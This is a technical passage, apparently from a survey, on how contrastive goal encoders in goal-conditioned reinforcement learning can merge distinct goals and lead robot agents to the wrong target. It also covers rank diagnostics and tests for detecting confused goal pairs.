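The merged agent goes left because left leads to A more often than right leads to B. The imbalance in the data, where A is nine times as common as B, is not the cause, since the denominator $p(A)+p(B)$ is the same for every action and does not affect the ranking. If going right led to B with occupancy 0.40, the merged agent would go right under both commands, however rarely the data contained that action.

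The balance of the data can still matter indirectly, because the occupancy reflects how the recorded agent behaved after each action. If the recorded agent usually turned back left after a push to the right, B's occupancy after that push is low, and the trained agent heads for A.

### Dithering or steady arrival

In a task with many steps, the shared preference has to persist from state to state. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 10, with A at cell 0 and B at cell 10, and a goal's occupancy is multiplied by 0.8 for each step of distance. From cell 4, moving left puts the agent 3 steps from A and 7 from B, so the merged numerator is proportional to 0.8³ + 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.722. Moving right puts it 5 steps from each, which gives 0.655. Moving left therefore has an advantage of log(0.722/0.655) ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.45 for an agent with separate embeddings whose goal is A.

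With a policy temperature of 1, the merged agent chooses left from cell 4 only 52% of the time and wanders around the middle of the corridor. With a temperature of 0.02, it chooses left 99% of the time, and the lead grows to 0.32 by cell 1, so the agent walks steadily to A. If it starts from cell 6, it walks steadily to B instead. This kind of merged agent reaches whichever goal is easier from where it starts, so a test with only one starting position would show only one of the two errors.

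### How the outcome depends on the encoder's placement

If ψ appears only in the critic, merged scores train the policy to go left under both commands, even though it sees the raw goal. The imitation term that Eysenbach and colleagues add for fixed datasets can counteract this. With it, they maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,f(s,a,g)+\lambda\log\pi(a_{\text{rec}}\mid s,g)$$

where $a$ is the policy's own action, $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded one and λ sets the weight of imitation. In the left-right example, every recorded action that led to B was a move to the right. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy goes right when told to reach B. The merged scores are log 1.5 and log 0.5, which differ by log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the objective is $-1.10(1-\lambda)q+\lambda\log q$ plus a constant. Its maximum is at

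$$q=\frac{\lambda}{1.10\,(1-\lambda)}$$

or at 1 if this exceeds 1. With λ = 0.05, the agent goes right only 5% of the time. With λ = 0.25 it does so 30% of the time, and above about 0.52 it always goes right. Imitation can therefore override a merged critic, but only if its weight is large compared with the critic's wrong preference.

The imitation term also has to pair each recorded action with a goal that it led to. Eysenbach and colleagues do this in their experiments on fixed datasets by using future states as goals. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng and colleagues give a formula that draws the goal independently of the recorded action, which would teach the policy the average action in each state, whatever the goal. But they describe the term as goal-conditioned, so their code may pair goals and actions differently.

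Training several critics could also help. On fixed datasets, Eysenbach and colleagues train two or five critics and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose each critic has its own goal encoder and only one encoder separates A from B. When the goal is B, the critic with that encoder gives left a very low score, which becomes the minimum. The minimum for right is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, from the critics that merge A and B, so the agent chooses right. Going from two critics to five raised success from 41.6% to 48.6% and from 49.3% to 54.1% in the two largest mazes, but these gains are close to the variation between runs. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the gains to extra capacity and did not test for merged goals.

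A policy that receives only ψ(g) cannot tell A and B apart, so it behaves identically under both commands. If an episode can end at only one of the two goals, the policy's success rates on A and B from any given start add up to at most 100%. For example, an agent that reaches A in 95% of trials reaches B in at most 5%.

Imitation can even make such a policy fail at both goals. In the left-right example, 90% of the recorded actions that led to either goal were moves to the left (0.18 against 0.02). If the policy outputs one average movement plus a little noise, as many robot policies do, it learns to move mostly left. But if the successful left and right moves in the data are equally common and equally large, the average movement is zero and the block stays where it is.

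### False-positive rewards

When ψ supplies the reward, the wrong goal state can itself pay. Take the reward $-\lVert\psi(s')-\psi(g)\rVert$ and an agent told to reach B. Let every state on the way be a distance $D$ from B's embedding, let A be only ε away, and let B take $k$ more steps to reach than A. Stopping at A costs ε at every later step, while continuing to B costs $D$ for $k$ more steps. Summing the discounted costs, an agent that optimises perfectly stops at A if

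$$\frac{\varepsilon}{D}<1-\gamma^{k}$$

With γ = 0.99 and B ten steps farther away, the agent stops at A if ε is less than 9.6% of $D$. The same inequality applies to a frozen CLIP encoder. If a picture of the block on the wrong side has a cosine of 0.99 with the goal picture, and pictures from earlier in the task have a cosine of 0.90, their distances from the goal picture are 0.14 and 0.45. The agent then leaves the block on the wrong side only if getting it to the correct side takes at least 38 more steps.

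A reward with a cut-off is riskier. If any CLIP similarity above 0.95 counted as success, either picture in one of Tong and colleagues' CLIP-blind pairs would pass when the other was the goal. An agent would then have no reason to continue, even if the correct goal were one step away. Those pairs are ordinary photographs, so they do not show how often this error would occur in robot scenes.

A contrastive critic can create the same incentive without an explicit reward. Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training aligns φ(s,a) with the average embedding of the future states it leads to. The score is then a discounted sum of similarities:

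$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}\,\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\Big]$$

Maximising this score is the same as collecting a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) in every state visited. The agent should therefore head for any state with an embedding similar to the goal's, whether or not that state is near the goal.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this prediction on an agent that trains by trying to reach one difficult goal, with no rewards or intermediate goals. At several points during training in a two-dimensional maze, they moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal. The agent headed for the nearest region with a goal-like embedding, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

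They then intervened on the embeddings directly. In a four-room maze, they gave a patch in the top-right room the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often than in a control run, and it frequently detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the true goal. When they instead gave all the states in one room the negative of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided the room and found other routes.

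This is the most direct evidence that an aliased embedding can redirect an agent, because the experimenters changed the embedding and recorded where the agent went. However, the alias was artificial, and the agent still reached the true goal in some episodes. The agent also had the same goal throughout the experiment, so the results do not show how often a user who asks for B gets A.

If the agent can visit a false goal, ordinary training may remove its attraction. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting in which the goal's embedding is fixed and the data do not contain the goal, that the similarity between visited states and the goal falls to zero. In one experiment, they set the goal to a random vector that belonged to no state. The state embeddings began close to this vector and gradually became orthogonal to it, starting with those in the room the agent visited first.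 The hand-set patch could not lose its attraction this way because its embedding was fixed. A frozen encoder has the same limitation, and an agent trained on a fixed dataset cannot collect new experience at the false goal.

### Arm matching

The best-known example of reaching the wrong target in robot manipulation is *arm matching*, in which the robot copies the arm's position from the goal image but leaves the object where it was. Zheng and colleagues describe it in a simulated task where the robot has to push a green block and then open a drawer. Earlier goal-conditioned methods matched the arm's position but did not move the block to its target.

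This case meets the conditions for an agent to consistently reach the wrong goal. The states "arm in place, block moved" and "arm in place, block not moved" look almost the same, and the robot can reach the second without touching the block.

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues compared their contrastive critic with GC-IQL, a goal-conditioned method that learns values from a fixed dataset. GC-IQL took its features from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The researchers first used both methods to score an image in which the gripper was in the right position but the object was not. GC-IQL gave it a high value, as if the robot had nearly finished the task, while the contrastive critic gave it a low one.

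Along a successful trajectory, the contrastive critic's values rose throughout. The GC-IQL critic's values fell as the arm moved away to deal with the block, reached their low point around step 30, and rose again as the arm approached its final position. An agent that followed the GC-IQL values would avoid the necessary detour to the block.

A related comparison supports this reading. Zheng and colleagues took points on a straight line between the embeddings of a starting image and a goal image, then found the real image whose embedding was closest to each point. With VAE embeddings, the object moved through the sequence without the arm touching it, whereas with contrastive embeddings, the arm first moved away from its final position to move the object.

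These failures occurred in non-contrastive baselines, and the contrastive method did better. They illustrate how an encoder that neglects the block can mislead an agent, but they are not evidence that contrastive training causes agents to match the arm's position while ignoring the block. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the contrastive loss avoids this problem by giving more weight to hard negatives. They show selected images and one trajectory, and do not count how many failed trials ended with the arm in place and the block unmoved.

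GC-IQL and the contrastive agent also differ in both their features and how they learn values, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Another experiment on the same task partly separates the two. The contrastive agent had a 53% higher success rate when Zheng and colleagues trained it directly on images than when they gave it VAE features. But PTP, an earlier method that plans intermediate goals, lost 55% of its performance without the VAE objective. The features therefore matter, but whether they help or harm depends on the method.

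The real-robot results, from a WidowX 250 arm trained on about 20,000 recorded demonstrations, are also consistent with arm matching. Only the contrastive agent made progress on two tasks, picking and placing a spoon and pushing a can, and both required moving an object. All methods performed similarly when the arm only had to reach for a toy eggplant, where matching the arm's position is close to success. But moving an object is also harder in general, and Zheng and colleagues do not report where the baselines left the arm and the object. With ten trials per task, the contrastive agent's 60% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 88%.

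### Attacks on goal representations

An attacker can try to create an alias by altering an input until its embedding resembles a different input's. In *Representation-Based Robustness in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yin, Wu and colleagues attacked agents trained on four simulated tasks with a Fetch robot arm. The agents' encoder embeds the state and goal together as a pair. The attack first builds a different pair by reversing the sign of the state, the goal or both. It then changes each input number by at most 0.1, following the gradient that moves the input's embedding closer to the reversed pair's. The attack needs access to the policy but not the critic.

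The effect depended strongly on how the agent had learned. These are the average discounted returns on the reaching task, which rewards the agent for each step it spends at the goal:

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Strongest representation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, an actor-critic method | 29.9 | 28.9 | 1.9 |
| GoFar, imitation weighted by a learned critic | 27.8 | 27.6 | 11.2 |
| GCSL, imitation of actions that reached a goal | 22.0 | 22.8 | 21.0 |

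Random noise of the same size as the attacks had almost no effect, so the damage to DDPG and GoFar came from the direction of the change rather than its size. Training DDPG on attacked inputs raised its return under the worst attack from 1.9 to 27.7. The same defence raised GoFar's return only from 11.2 to 14.0.

These results show that small input changes can disrupt a goal-conditioned policy through its representation. They do not show that the arm went to a different goal, because Yin and colleagues measured only the lost return. An arm that shook in place would score as badly as one that moved smoothly to the wrong position. It is also unclear how much of the loss came from altering the goal. Yin and colleagues list separate attacks on states, goals and both in the caption of the results table, but in the main text they say that the results come from altering states alone. None of the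 three agents had a contrastively trained encoder.

### Rival explanations

An agent can reach the wrong target even when ψ keeps the two goals well apart, because its critic may estimate values poorly. This is a serious possibility for arm matching. The simulated dataset contained separate demonstrations of actions such as pushing a block or opening a drawer, and no trajectory went all the way from a test's starting state to its goal, so each method had to join short pieces of experience to estimate the value of the full task. An agent that did this badly could undervalue moving the block first, even if its encoder represented the block accurately.

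A contrastive critic can rank actions well without measuring distance reliably. When Zheng and colleagues used their critic to plan intermediate goals, success on a pick-and-place task fell by 30 percentage points. They suggest that the critic's training does not produce a true distance between the current state and the goal. Under aliasing, the scores for goals A and B should be nearly equal for every action, while a value error can leave them far apart and still put the wrong action first.

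Weak exploration also produces an agent that can reach A but not B, because its data contain few visits to B. This is hard to separate from aliasing, since training does little to make an encoder distinguish a goal that rarely appears in the data. Bastankhah and colleagues found that the choice of training goals affects both the embeddings and exploration. In the four-room maze, an agent that always pursued one difficult goal learned to give visited places embeddings unlike that goal's. When goals were drawn uniformly from the maze, this separation did not develop and the agent explored less effectively.

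However, removing all sharing between states is a poor solution. When Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the embedding vectors with a table that stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Sharing can make the agent mistake one state for another, but it also lets the agent rule out many states after visiting a few.

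Unfamiliar images can also cause failure. Eysenbach and colleagues tested an agent that pushed an object to its goal in 78% of trials. When they changed the object's colour from black to red, the agent still succeeded in 73% of trials, but when they changed the table from white to yellow, it failed in all 100. They suggest that the table matters because it fills so much of the image. They report success rates but not final positions, so it is unclear whether the agent pursued a wrong goal or failed in some other way.

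Partial observability, where the images do not show everything that matters, can reduce performance even when ψ is not at fault. In another pushing task, Eysenbach and colleagues attached the camera to the moving hand, so that a wall hid the puck at the start. Success fell from 75% to about 35%. Zheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the one simulated task where their contrastive agent did worse than GC-IQL and plain imitation. The robot had to close a drawer, but a block hid the handle.

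Hidden objects in the goal image create an alias before the encoder is involved. If the arm covers the whole area where the block could be, the photographs of the left-hand and right-hand goals may be identical. No encoder can then separate them, so the user has to take the goal photograph from another angle or with the arm out of the way.

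## Measuring how many dimensions the goal embeddings use

If an arm keeps pushing the block left when commanded to push it right, a simple first check on the goal encoder ψ is to count how many dimensions its embeddings use. This requires only the trained encoder and a set of goals, with no labels or robot trials. The count can reveal complete or dimensional collapse, but not which goals the encoder has merged.

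### Choosing goals, layers and checkpoints

The sample should include roughly equal numbers of each kind of goal users may command, rather than follow the frequencies in the training data. If most recorded photographs show the arm moving above an untouched block, a random sample mostly reflects how ψ encodes the arm. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so a thousand frames from ten trajectories contain much less variety than one frame from each of a thousand trajectories.

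Embedding a second sample from a single context is worthwhile because an encoder that recognises only the table can spread its vectors over every available dimension if the first sample contains hundreds of tables. If the same encoder embedded photographs of one table with the block in many positions, the vectors would have almost no variance.

The relevant layer is the one the critic or policy receives, usually ψ's output. Measuring the last hidden layer as well helps locate a problem. If the hidden layer varies along many directions but the output varies along only a few, the final layer is discarding the rest.

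The same goals should then go through the encoder before training and at regular checkpoints, for several random seeds. The untrained encoder is a useful baseline because similar-looking photographs can produce a low-rank embedding even before training.

### Four summaries of the spectrum

Let $z_i=\psi(g_i)$ be the embeddings of $N$ goals and $\bar z$ their mean. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}$$

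Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along independent directions, and $p_k=\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is the share of direction $k$. Four numbers summarise them:

- **Total variance** is $\sum_k\lambda_k$. It is zero under complete collapse.
- **Effective rank** is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$, the exponential of the entropy of the shares.
- **Participation ratio** is $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, which gives small directions less weight than effective rank does.
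- **The 99% count** is the smallest $k$ for which $p_1+\dots+p_k\ge 0.99$.

Suppose a four-dimensional embedding has shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The large share contributes 0.030 to the entropy and each small one 0.046, for a total of 0.168, so the effective rank is $e^{0.168}\approx1.18$. The participation ratio is $1/(0.9409+0.0003)\approx1.06$. The 99% count is 3, although the embeddings hardly vary along the second and third directions.

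Papers differ on whether they take these shares from eigenvalues or from singular values. The singular values of the centred embedding matrix are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes the spectrum look flatter:

| Embeddings | Effective rank | Participation ratio | 99% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in four directions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The example, from eigenvalues | 1.18 | 1.06 | 3 |
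| The example, from singular values | 2.23 | 1.65 | 4 |

Papers also use different names for these measures. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the entropy formula to singular values. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) uses "effective rank" for the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the total sum. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report the effective rank of a covariance matrix. A value from one paper is therefore a poor benchmark for another encoder unless the formulas match.

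Total variance belongs in every report because the other three numbers depend only on each direction's share of the variance. If all embeddings shrink towards one point by a factor of a million, the effective rank stays the same.

Small samples make a spectrum look more uneven than it is. For a 64-dimensional Gaussian embedding with equal variance in every direction, 256 goals give a participation ratio of about 51, and 10,000 goals give about 63.6. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 images gave highly accurate estimates for embeddings that mostly had 2,048 dimensions.

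### Centring and rescaling

Subtracting the mean embedding, as the covariance formula does, can change the result a lot. Suppose the goal vectors have variance 1 in each of ten directions and also share a component of length 10 in an eleventh. The effective rank is 10 with the mean subtracted. Without subtraction, the shared component dominates, and the effective rank is 1.7 when computed from eigenvalues or 6.3 from singular values. The formulas in Garrido et al. and Gulcehre et al. use the raw embedding matrix, so they include any shared component.

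A test of whether ψ separates goals should first subtract the mean embedding, because a component that every goal shares cannot distinguish them. The length of the mean vector is still worth recording, because a shared component makes it easier for the critic to produce an offset that changes how actions rank.

Scaling each embedding to length 1 makes sense only if the agent does the same. The agents in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* do, and they explored much worse without it, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues got better results from unnormalised embeddings. Rescaling each coordinate separately to variance 1 is a mistake in either case, because it makes a coordinate that barely varies look as important as the rest.

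With an inner-product critic, multiplying one coordinate of ψ by a nonzero constant and dividing the same coordinate of φ by it changes the spectrum of ψ but not the scores. In the example with shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), suppose that the coordinates of φ are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 along the first direction and 97 along each of the others. Each direction then contributes 0.97 to the variance of the scores, so the scores use all four directions equally even though the goal embeddings have an effective rank of 1.18.

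For such a critic, the spectrum of the scores is more informative. One scores a fixed set of state-action pairs against all the goals, subtracts each pair's average over goals, and uses the squared singular values of the resulting matrix in place of the eigenvalues. If the set contains several actions from each state, one can also subtract each goal's average over those actions, which leaves only the differences that affect how actions are ranked. A policy that receives ψ(g) directly, or a critic based on distance, depends on ψ's own scale, so the ordinary covariance spectrum is appropriate for these.

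### Recent measurements in reinforcement learning

The only check of a contrastive encoder among the recent examples measures variance alone. *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, which rewards an agent for visiting states with unpredictable futures, plots the variance of its 64-dimensional embeddings during training in simulated robot environments. The variance stays steady for most of the run, which rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. If half the embeddings sat at one point on the unit sphere and half at the opposite point, their total variance would be the maximum possible for unit vectors, but their effective rank would be 1.

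*R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked effective rank itself, but in an encoder of states rather than goals. The encoder learns by self-prediction, predicting the next state's embedding from the current embedding and the action, without negatives. The agent made 20 training updates per environment step, so it reused each piece of experience many times. On Humanoid-Run, where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the effective rank of the baseline, TD7, fell progressively.

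They then added a penalty on correlations between embedding coordinates and another on coordinates with too little variance. With both penalties, the effective rank stayed high and stable. When they subtracted the mean before computing the correlations, the effective rank fell almost as it had in the baseline. This centring is part of the training loss and is a separate choice from centring in the measurement.

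The rows of a transition matrix sum to 1, so a vector with the same entry for every state is its leading eigenvector. Their explanation is that centring removes this vector, which they regard as information about the global dynamics. But a feature with the same value in every state cannot help to tell states apart, so it is unclear why removing it should make the encoder lose so many other dimensions. The centred penalty also gave lower returns on Dog-Trot, a task with a simulated dog, which gives the practical finding some further support.

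Song and colleagues chose Humanoid-Run to show the difference most clearly, so the size of the effect there is probably not typical. On Humanoid-Stand with one update per step, however, the penalised encoder had the lower effective rank, 65.0 against 76.5. They interpret this as efficient compression, while at 20 updates they interpret a higher rank as healthy. Both interpretations may be right, but if either a higher or a lower rank can be good, the measure is useful only if the designer decides beforehand what result would indicate a problem.

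Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) give the most complete protocol in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents play grid-world games, and some are also trained to predict a short text describing their own position, goal and progress. Nasir and colleagues saved 40 checkpoints in each of ten training runs per method and measured how many dimensions were used by the encoding of the current observation and by the output of the memory network that follows it. If only the output loses dimensions, the problem lies in the memory network.

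At each checkpoint, they computed the effective rank and 99% count from singular values, the participation ratio from covariance eigenvalues, and the fraction of *dormant units*, whose mean activation is below 2.5% of the layer's average. For an output layer with positive and negative values, the mean absolute activation is safer, because a unit that swings between −1 and 1 can average zero. The rank measures did not collapse in agents with the text-prediction task and differed markedly from those of ordinary agents.

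This difference does not show that a higher rank made the agents better. Nasir and colleagues note that these measures also rise when an agent learns to complete its task. The ordinary agents failed many tasks that the others solved, so their lower rank could be a result of those failures.

### Whether rank predicts performance

Garrido and colleagues make the strongest case that effective rank predicts an encoder's accuracy. They trained 110 image encoders with five methods, varying settings such as the temperature and learning rate, and tested them on 11 datasets. Within a method, encoders with a higher effective rank generally classified images more accurately. Choosing settings by effective rank alone lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, compared with choosing them by accuracy on labelled ImageNet images. The gap was sometimes larger, as when they trained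 SimCLR on photographs of plants and animals. There, the temperature chosen by rank gave 27.1% accuracy, against 28.6% for the best temperature.

Their theoretical argument concerns linear classifiers. If the embeddings have rank $R$, the matrix of the classifier's outputs has rank at most $R+1$, so a low rank limits how well the classifier can fit many classes. The benefit of a higher rank levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. A goal-conditioned agent instead has to order actions from best to worst, and a thousand goals may call for actions that vary in only a few ways.

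Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method. Experiments by Giakoumoglou and colleagues illustrate why. The ranks below describe the 256-dimensional output of the projector, the small network between the encoder and the loss. The first encoder had no prediction loss:

| Training objective | Effective rank | Classification accuracy |
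|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss alone | 166.0 | 41.8% |
| Contrastive and prediction losses, Gaussian regulariser | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive and prediction losses, variance and covariance penalty | 248.4 | 51.1% |
| Alignment without negatives, prediction loss, Gaussian regulariser | 9.4 | 49.2% |

The variance and covariance penalty filled almost the whole space but produced a less accurate encoder than the Gaussian regulariser. The encoder with an effective rank of 9.4 was more accurate than the one with 166.0. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that effective rank is "a collapse diagnostic, not a quality score". Their measurements need some caution, because their table gives a rank of 164.5 for an encoder that the text describes as low-rank.

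In reinforcement learning, the relation between rank and performance depends heavily on which runs are compared. Earlier work had found that agents trained on fixed datasets often performed worse when the last hidden layer of their value network lost rank. Gulcehre and colleagues tested this on a large scale, mostly with Q-learning on recorded Atari games. When they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm with a small batch size, higher-rank networks earned higher returns. When they included a wider range of models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some low-rank networks matched the best returns from the narrow comparison, and some high-rank networks played badly.

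The activation function accounted for part of this. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks above the median rank had normalised scores 1.15 higher than those below it. For networks with tanh units, which output values between −1 and 1, the difference was 0.19. On Asterix, the differences were 0.09 for ReLU and 0.01 for tanh. Switching from ReLU to tanh also raised the 99% count by about 67 directions, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54, so ordinary design choices can change the measure substantially.

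The measured rank also depends on when in training it is taken. In the ReLU networks, the rank often dropped to a single digit within a few updates, without harming performance, and then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it dropped again, usually along with the returns, while many ReLU units stopped responding to any input. Gulcehre and colleagues saw this second drop only in methods that train values towards the network's own estimates. A contrastive critic trained on recorded future states doesn't use such targets, so its rank may not follow the same pattern.

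None of these experiments measured how the rank of a contrastive goal encoder relates to success at reaching goals. The most defensible way to use rank is to compare runs with the same architecture, loss and goal sample. If one seed ends with an effective rank of 3 and four others end near 20, that seed deserves a closer look. A rank of 3 alone is not a reason to reject an encoder, since Zheng and colleagues got their best success rates from embeddings with only 16 dimensions.

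### A merged pair at high rank, and a useful encoder at rank 1

One merged pair barely changes the spectrum. Suppose an encoder gives each of 64 goals its own axis in a 64-dimensional space. After centring, 63 directions have equal variance. A second encoder is identical except that goal 2 receives the same vector as goal 1:

| | All goals separate | Goals 1 and 2 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.0000 | 0.9995 |
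| Effective rank | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Participation ratio | 63.0 | 61.1 |
| 99% count | 63 | 62 |

If goal 1 is the block on the left of the table where a user works every day and goal 2 is the block on the right, the second encoder is useless for that user. A difference of 1.4 in effective rank could easily be smaller than the variation between seeds, and it would shrink further with thousands of goals in the sample. Finding such a pair requires the methods in "Testing whether particular goals are confused".

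A single direction can be enough when the goals differ in only one way. Suppose a block slides along a rail, a goal is a position $x$ between 0 and 60 cm, and a push $a$ from state $s$ leaves the block at position $y$. Take the vectors $\phi(s,a)=(y,-y^2)$ and $\psi(x)=(2x,1)$. The score is

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(x)=2xy-y^2=x^2-(x-y)^2$$

For a given goal, the best push leaves the block closest to $x$. The agent can choose the best push for every goal position on the rail, although its goal embeddings vary along only one direction and have an effective rank of exactly 1. Centring the embeddings removes their constant second coordinate, but the critic depends on it. Without that coordinate, the score would be $2xy$, and the agent would push the block as far as possible for every goal except 0.

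On an open table, the block can move in two dimensions, and one embedding direction is no longer enough to distinguish all its positions. If the encoder's output varies along a single line, it can be written as one continuous numerical function of the block's position, assuming that small movements of the block change the photograph only slightly. Any such function on a circle takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So if the block's targets include a circle 40 cm across, the encoder must give the same vector to two targets 40 cm apart.

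## Testing whether particular goals are confused

A designer who has listed the matched goal pairs that ψ must keep apart can test each pair directly. The easiest test needs only photographs and the encoder, while the most demanding needs dozens of robot trials per goal. It makes sense to run the easier tests on every pair and reserve robot trials for the pairs that look doubtful and a few that look fine, because an agent can confuse two goals that pass all the easier tests.

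### Distance compared with ordinary variation

A raw distance between two goal embeddings has no fixed scale. Dividing by the distance between views of the same goal supplies one:

$$r(A,B)=\frac{\lVert\psi(x_A)-\psi(x_B)\rVert}{w}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are photographs that differ only in the attribute under test. The denominator $w$ is the root-mean-square distance between the embeddings of two photographs of the same goal, taken in different light or with the arm resting in a different position.

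As an invented example, suppose $w$ is 0.10, the left and right photographs are 0.12 apart, and photographs of a red and a blue block are 0.90 apart. Dividing by $w$ gives ratios of 1.2 for side and 9 for colour. A ratio near 1 means that moving the block across the table changes the embedding about as much as the change in light at dusk does. Methods that use plain distances, such as a reward of $-\lVert\psi(s')-\psi(g)\rVert$, then cannot reliably distinguish left from right.

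A policy network that receives ψ(g) may still recover the side. If the variation between views spreads evenly over 64 directions, its standard deviation along any one direction is 0.10/√128 ≈ 0.009, and the two goals are more than 13 standard deviations apart. If all the variation lies along the line from A to B, the goals are 1.7 standard deviations apart, and even the best threshold misclassifies about 20% of photographs. When the ratio is low, it is therefore worth measuring the variation along that line as well, using one set of photographs to find the line and another to measure the variation.

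The closest published measure is the *latent error rate* in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (2021), which divides the distance between two views of one state by the length of the embedding. Agents whose encoders had a lower rate coped better with backgrounds they had not seen in training. However, an encoder that gives every image the same vector has a rate of zero, so the method also includes a loss that pushes different observations apart. Adding the same long vector to every embedding would also lower the rate, without changing the distances between them. No published work seems to have used the matched-pair ratio on a contrastive goal encoder.

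### Nearest neighbours and probes

Nearest-neighbour retrieval shows which attributes dominate the embedding. For each goal photograph, the tester finds the photograph from another trajectory with the closest embedding, then counts how often such pairs share each attribute. The search has to exclude photographs from the same trajectory because adjacent frames are almost identical. If 98% of neighbours show the same table but only 51% show the block on the same side, which is about chance when the two sides are equally common, ψ arranges goals by table.

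Retrieval can miss an attribute that ψ encodes clearly but less strongly than another, and its results depend on which photographs are available. Zheng and colleagues scored their retrievals between a starting image and a goal image by adding up how far each retrieved image was from its proper place in a recorded trajectory. Contrastive embeddings had a lower error than VAE embeddings or raw pixels. This error measures whether states are in the right order along a route, but not whether two alternative goals are distinct.

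*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for a whole maze, mapping the embedding distance from every position to the goal. In a run where a contrastive agent stalled, the low-distance region extended into parts of the maze that the agent never reached. The paper does not attribute the failure to the distance map, because the policy received the raw goal rather than its embedding, although the critic that trained the policy did use ψ.

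A *probe* is a small model, often linear, that learns to predict an attribute from frozen embeddings. Holding out whole tables prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising them. If a flexible probe with plenty of labelled examples stays at chance, the attribute is probably missing from the embeddings. A successful probe is much weaker evidence that the critic can tell the goals apart, because its weights are trained separately and can amplify a difference that the critic hardly uses.

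Suppose ψ encodes the block's side in only one coordinate, which is +0.001 for left and −0.001 for right. A linear probe can multiply this coordinate by 1,000 and classify every goal correctly. But if no φ(s,a) is longer than 10, the critic's scores for the two goals differ by at most 0.02, far less than the 2.30 that separated the two pushes in the earlier arm example.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) shows how little a probe can reveal about behaviour. It tested linear probes on several world models, networks that predict future embeddings so that an agent can plan with them, in PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. R² is the share of variance that the probe explains, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the mean:

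| World model | Success | R², state | R², action towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Inverse-only | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| All-heads | 71.3% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DA-LeWM | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| No-SIGReg (collapsed) | 2.0% | −6.14 | −0.67 |

The probes easily identify the collapsed model but give almost no information about the other four. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM in a two-room environment, a linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977 even though training had not converged.

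Sakib and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tried to predict maze distances from goal representations. A nonlinear probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on raw coordinates, on a frozen random projection of them and on a learned representation. In a fixed maze, a goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else, so a strong probe can predict those distances from any code that identifies the goal. Running the same probe on an untrained encoder shows how much of a good score comes from training.

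Labels should also be chosen so that a probe cannot predict them just by recognising the scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) probes two robot policies that follow written instructions. It gives each scene several possible targets and uses the one in the current instruction as the label, even if a different target originally went with the scene. A separate probe predicts the scene. For the arm, the equivalent is to photograph both block positions at every table.

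### Critic scores, actions and true distances

The next test checks whether the rest of the agent responds to the difference between A and B. For each goal, the tester scores several actions in many states and records the critic's best action and the policy's chosen action in each state.

The choice of test states matters more than their number. Suppose the arm is still approaching the block in 900 of 1,000 states, where the correct action is much the same for both goals. An agent that separates the goals perfectly will then act much the same under both in 90% of states, compared with 100% for an agent that has merged them. The two agents differ only in the 100 states where the arm is ready to push, so agreement in those states should be reported separately.

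When the critic prefers the same action for both goals, merged embeddings are one possible cause, and the arbitrary offset that InfoNCE leaves in the scores is another. A double difference separates the two. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, it is

$$[f(s,a_1,A)-f(s,a_2,A)]-[f(s,a_1,B)-f(s,a_2,B)]$$

With an inner-product critic, the double difference equals $(\phi(s,a_1)-\phi(s,a_2))\cdot(\psi(A)-\psi(B))$, and any offset $h(s,a)$ cancels. For merged goals, it is close to zero. In the earlier example, where an offset made the arm push right for both goals, it is (1.10 − 1.80) − (−1.20 − 4.10) = 4.60, the same as without the offset. The goal encoder therefore separates the two goals, and retraining ψ would not help.

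Comparing the critic with the policy further narrows down the source of the confusion. If the critic ranks actions correctly for each of two goals but the policy acts the same way for both, the fault lies in how the policy was trained. If the policy distinguishes goals that the critic merges, it has probably learned the difference by imitation.

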